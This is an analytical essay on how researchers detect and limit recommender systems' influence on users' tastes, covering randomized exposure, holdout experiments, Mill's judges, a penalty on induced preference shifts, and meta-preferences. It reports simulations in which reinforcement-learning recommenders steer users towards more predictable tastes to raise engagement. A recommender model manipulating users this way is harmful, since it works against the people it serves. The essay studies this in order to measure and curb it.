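A less demanding approach is to leave the recommender running and occasionally replace one of its choices with a random item. Gao, Li and colleagues did this for about two weeks on the Chinese video app Kuaishou (*KuaiRand*, 2022). They drew the random videos from a pool of 7,583 and recorded 12 kinds of response, including likes and viewing time. The published data cover 27,285 users and nearly 1.2 million showings of random videos, about 43 per user, compared with 322 million ordinary recommendations over a month.

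This method could show whether someone using a music player would play opera now. But random items measure the tastes people have after years of using the system. If the listener skips the opera, that doesn't show whether they never liked it or lost interest because they never heard any. Gao and colleagues also inserted the videos without users knowing, and kept only users who had seen at least ten of them, which probably favours heavy users.

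The random videos correct a bias in the recommender's data, which is a different problem from a change in the user's preferences. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) separates the two and points out that the data can be biased even when preferences never change. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) offers a statistical correction for the effect of recommendations on which items people rate, but it assumes that all the ratings reflect one fixed set of true preferences. If the recommendations have changed those preferences, the corrected estimate will include the change.

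### Taking the influence away

If a preference depends on a system's continued influence, it should fade when the influence stops. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google checks for such effects. Two groups see different versions of Google's search advertising for several months, and then both see the same version. If the groups were alike to begin with, any difference in how often they click during this "post-period" must come from what they saw earlier.

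This method gives a result only at the end. To follow the change over time, Google also shows the new version to a new random set of users each day, for that day only, and compares them with users who have had it for months. Both groups see the same advertising that day but differ in what they saw before. People's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, and *Focus on the Long-Term*, the paper behind the method, attributes the changes to the quality of the advertisements people had previously seen or clicked. Partly because of such studies, Google halved the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages over two years.

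The method can show that exposure changed people's behaviour on average, but a change in their willingness to click on advertisements is not necessarily a change in taste. People may have learned that the advertisements were useless and still want the same products.

A thermostat's influence is harder to withdraw, because a house always has some temperature. Suppose one group of occupants has lived at 20 °C and another at 24 °C, and both move to 22 °C. Their preferred temperatures differ by 3 °C at first and by 0.4 °C after four weeks. This change shows that their earlier rooms caused the difference, but not that 22 °C is their baseline. If both groups had moved to 20 °C, they would have converged on 20.5 °C. People with no baseline would also converge, because they would come to prefer the temperature of whichever room they shared.

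Giving the occupant control of the temperature would reveal more. Suppose an occupant who prefers 20.5 °C can effortlessly keep the room at whatever temperature they like. The room temperature then has no influence of its own on their preference, which gradually returns towards the baseline, reaching about 21.5 °C after ten weeks. An occupant without a baseline would continue to prefer 20.5 °C indefinitely. In a real home, the effort of adjusting the temperature spoils the test, because an occupant who doesn't bother to correct half a degree could leave the room at 20 °C and never drift back.

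A recommender can also prolong an influence after its original cause has gone. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment with a temporary campaign intended to promote social good. The campaign changed what people did, the recommender learned from their behaviour, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. Someone who saw only the lasting rise in engagement might conclude that people's tastes had changed. To rule out the recommender's learning as the cause, a music service would have to give both groups identical playlists instead of letting the player use what it had learned about each listener.

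Withdrawing an influence shows whether a preference needs that influence to last, but not whether the preference was good for the person. People who stop listening to string quartets may gradually lose their appreciation of them, while a smoker's craving can persist for years after the last cigarette.

### Judges who know both

John Stuart Mill proposed in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that one pleasure is better than another if all or almost all of those who have experienced both decidedly prefer it. People who have known only one can't compare them. Researchers only have to find people who have experienced both and ask which they prefer. If these people agree regardless of which they experienced first, their preference seems less likely to be a product of their own histories.

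By this test, heated homes in northern China are better in winter than unheated homes in the south, because people who had moved in either direction preferred the northern indoor temperatures in the survey by Luo and colleagues. The test doesn't show which region's humidity is better, because each group preferred the humidity it had grown up with.

But adaptation alone could produce this agreement about heating. Suppose people have no baseline, and each year their comfort temperature moves 90% of the way towards the temperature of a warmer home but only 20% of the way towards that of a cooler one. Northern homes are at 20 °C and southern homes at 10 °C. The table shows what migrants would prefer a year after moving.

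| Migrants | Comfort temperature (°C) | Distance from northern homes (°C) | Distance from southern homes (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| South to north | 19 | 1 | 9 |
| North to south | 18 | 2 | 8 |

Both groups would prefer the heated homes. Yet in this model, lifelong residents of the two regions are equally content, and each home is better only for someone used to it. If comfort instead adjusted slowly in both directions, recent migrants would prefer what they grew up with, as they did for humidity. Consistent with this, Luo and colleagues found that people became harder to please about humidity after moving in either direction, then slowly adjusted. Different speeds of adaptation could therefore explain both the preference for heated homes and the preference for familiar humidity, without any shared preference for warmth.

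Other evidence from the survey counts against this explanation. Someone arriving from the south with a comfort temperature of 10 °C should find a northern home too hot, but even migrants in their first year there mostly found the temperature comfortable. Of all those who had moved north, only 3% called the homes hot and about 60% called them neutral. If lifelong southerners had fully adapted, most would have called their own homes neutral, but most did not. A shared preference for a warmer room, softened by adaptation, therefore seems more likely. This evidence supports that conclusion more strongly than the migrants' agreement does.

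A further check is to look at migrants who have lived in the south for a long time. In the model, northern migrants' comfort temperature falls to about 14 °C after four years in the south, and they then prefer southern homes. If people who had lived there for decades still preferred heating, adaptation would be a much less plausible explanation. Luo and colleagues break down migrants' ratings of their new region by time since the move, but not their ratings of the old one, so the published figures don't show whether their preference reverses. If northerners adapted by only 5% a year, the reversal would take 14 years.

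The judges may also know less than they seem to. The newcomers to Southampton whom Amin and Teli studied could use their heating to recreate their old indoor climates, so moving didn't necessarily give them experience of a new one. Most people who know both pop and opera chose to get to know opera, perhaps because they were already likely to enjoy it. A researcher could avoid that bias by picking people at random and persuading them to listen to opera for a year, but many would probably drop out.

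Mill anticipated the difficulty that some people who have known the better pleasure give it up. He thought they had often lost the capacity to enjoy it for lack of opportunity, which may be true of the listener whose player stopped offering opera. But if Mill's followers can dismiss any judge who disagrees on that ground, the test can never count against the pleasures they favour.

### Predicting how tastes will move

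Experiments can measure a system's influence only after people have used it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to predict the influence of a recommender before anyone uses it. Their estimator learns from records of the lists that earlier recommenders showed people and what people chose from them:

1. A neural network reads a user's history and estimates what the user likes now.
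2. A rule of noisy choice, like the one described earlier, turns that estimate into a probability for each item on the next list. During training, the network adjusts its estimates to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.
3. To test a new recommender, the program generates a list from it, simulates the user's choice, adds both to the history and repeats the process.

The network can therefore learn how tastes change without being given a formula. But it needs records from varied recommenders, for the same reason that the thermostat needed two temperatures. It also needs a correct rule for how people choose. If people often pick the top item to save effort, a rule that leaves out effort will make it seem that they like the item. Carroll and colleagues found that the estimates remained fairly good with one incorrect rule, though they had chosen that rule themselves.

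They then used the predictions to discourage unwanted influence. They trained the recommender on the sum of three scores for the items a user chose, based on the user's current preferences, the user's initial preferences, and the "natural" preferences that the user would have developed with random recommendations. The recommender is therefore penalized for getting users to like things that they would have disliked under their initial or natural preferences.

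Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, who followed a version of the theory of chosen preferences and tended to adopt tastes that made what they expected to see more enjoyable. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, so a recommender could raise engagement by steering users towards those tastes. They designed the simulation this way to see whether the penalty would work when a recommender could gain from changing people. The table shows the results for recommenders trained directly on these users. The short-sighted recommenders considered only the next choice, while the reinforcement learning ones planned ahead.

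| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning achieved the highest engagement, at 7.49, but the same items had almost no value when judged by users' initial tastes, at −0.08. With the penalty, engagement fell to 5.28 and the value by initial tastes rose to 6.21. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it is about 30%, which few companies would accept. The penalised recommender's choices also suited users' initial tastes better than their current ones, so it may have kept serving some tastes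 that users no longer had.

The penalised recommenders were trained to maximise the sum, so it is unsurprising that the sum improved. The improvement shows that the penalty changed what the recommenders did, but it doesn't show that users were better off.

In practice, a company would have to rely on the estimator, which overrated the most manipulative system. It estimated that the reinforcement learning recommender without a penalty scored 2.05 under natural preferences, when the true score was −1.09. It still ranked the penalised version higher. When Carroll and colleagues trained the recommenders entirely on simulated choices from the estimator, the penalised one again did far better by the true scores, with a sum of 15.52 against 3.36.

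### Whether random recommendations are neutral

Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare a recommender's effect on people's tastes with how those tastes would develop if people could see everything on offer and had full control over how their tastes changed. Nobody can collect such data, so the researchers use random recommendations as a substitute because these are at least not chosen to serve the recommender's objective.

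But people adapt to random exposure too. Suppose a thermostat picks temperatures at random between 16 and 26 °C, with an average of 21 °C. The occupant with a baseline of 22 °C will end up preferring about 21.3 °C on average. With a range of 18 to 28 °C, the occupant will end up preferring about 22.8 °C, so whoever chooses the range affects the supposedly natural preference. Similarly, random recommendations from a music library that is nine-tenths pop will be mostly pop, so whoever stocked the library strongly influences which tastes count as natural.

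Random recommendations also differ from life without a recommender, where people hear songs from friends, follow up artists they like and avoid what bores them. In simulations by Curmei and co-authors, random recommendations left users close to indifferent between everything, which is an odd standard for healthy taste. Carroll and colleagues claim only that natural shifts are probably safe, and they accept that the penalty will also discourage some harmless or welcome changes.

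Nobody appears to have since tested the estimator and penalty on real users. Such a test would be difficult because nobody can observe a person's true preferences directly to check the estimates. A company with hold-out groups could still check part of the method by having the estimator predict what people will choose after they switch from one recommender to another. If the predictions were wrong, there would be little reason to trust its estimates of their preferences.

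### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that a comparison with random recommendations doesn't show whether a change in taste is welcome. Some people are glad that a recommender changed their taste. Ashton and Franklin argue that a system has to learn people's meta-preferences to know which changes they welcome.

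*Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) discusses meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, likes a film but wishes they didn't. One of the paper's two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because they feel they are missing out. The paper also discusses people's views about how their preferences should change. A listener might be happy to learn to love opera from a friend or a course, but object to a music player that achieved the same thing by slipping arias between pop songs.

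Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask people before showing them something likely to change their tastes, much as film ratings warn people about content. It could also tell people what it has inferred about them. A listener who learns that the system has classified them as a fan of 1970s musicals could reply that they played the music for a party.

Asking for consent requires a good prediction of how the person will change, and so a model of the kind that Carroll and colleagues tried to build. People who agree in advance may also not know what they are agreeing to, since they can be poor at predicting how their tastes will change.

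Some evidence suggests that people like to state what they want. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) describes a recommender that people can steer in ordinary language. In a study of 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, people found it more satisfying than a version with only the usual filters, and rated it 6.2 against 3.2 for ease of expressing their preferences. But the study took half an hour, so it can't show whether people would have made the same requests a year earlier or would stand by them a year later.

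*Recognising the importance of preference change* notes that many companies have abandoned stated preferences because they predict behaviour less well. That is a poor reason to ignore them when inferring values. If someone keeps watching a programme they wish they could give up, their past viewing will predict what they watch tomorrow better than the wish will, but the wish is better evidence that something is wrong.

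The main weakness of this approach is that people's answers can adapt too. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, since a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy. But they admit that a recommender could first change people's meta-preferences and then change their tastes with their permission. How easy that would be is an open question. After a year with an automatic player, its owner might come to see choosing music as a chore and sincerely approve of letting the player shape their taste.

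Asking people whether they approve of a system before they use it avoids the system's influence, but not earlier influences. It also lets people reject an alternative they haven't tried. A better check is to randomly assign people to different versions of the system and ask them after they have lived with it. If 70% of owners who spent the winter at 20 °C approve of a thermostat that changes their comfort temperature to save energy, but only 50% of those who spent it at 24 °C do, then the thermostats have influenced the answers. Agreement between the groups is some reassurance, though both thermostats may have shifted opinion equally.

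### What behaviour leaves open

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that knowing what a person would do in every possible situation, after every possible history, would not settle what the person wants. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents the person's wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together, and for any reward function there is a planner that produces exactly that behaviour.

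After a winter at 20 °C, for example, an owner turns the heating down whenever the room reaches 22 °C. Several descriptions fit:

- The owner wants a cooler room and acts sensibly.
- The owner wants nothing, and turns the heating down as a reflex.
- The owner wants a warmer room and always does the opposite of what would help.

The last two sound absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't dismiss them as needlessly complicated if complexity means the length of the shortest computer program that generates a description. Any description that fits must be able to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself. The reflex account needs almost nothing beyond that program. The contrary account is the sensible one with both the wants and the way the owner acts on them reversed, which adds only a few symbols.

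A realistic description would probably be longer, because it has to specify people's errors in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. Their result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right answer is very short.

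The same problem affects the idea of an imprint. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann add a system that can change how a person behaves. The person's preferences may have changed, and they are acting rationally on the new ones, or they may still have their old preferences, and the system has stopped them from acting on them. Both descriptions fit the behaviour before and after the change. The experiments with two temperatures can show that the occupant's slope is 0.75 and that their choices drift back to 22 °C, but not whether 20.5 °C was a real preference while it lasted.

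An observer therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. Even a few can settle a lot, but different ones lead to different answers from the same evidence:

| Assumption | What the occupant wants after a winter at 20 °C |
|---|---|
| People choose what they want at the time, apart from random slips | 20.5 °C |
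| What people drift back to when they have control counts for more than what they have adapted to | 22 °C |
| A considered wish counts for more than a feeling of comfort | Whatever the occupant says on reflection, perhaps 19 °C to save fuel |

People make assumptions like these about each other all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions they did not learn from observation. A designer could use those shared assumptions, but they may be least useful when tastes change, because people disagree about such cases. People's judgements of their own values are not a fixed standard either, since even the order in which questions are asked can affect them.

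Knowing how someone reaches a decision can also help. In another appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob and matches his bet. She may want to win, and have judged from the cards that her hand is probably better. Or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to seduce him, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. These opposite goals lead to the same move. If we could see whether she was calculating from the cards or from Bob's manner, and understood what her calculations referred to, we could tell which goal she had. A skin sensor might similarly show whether the occupant was physically too warm before turning the heating down, but someone would still have to decide whether warm skin or a wish for a warmer house is better evidence of what the occupant values.
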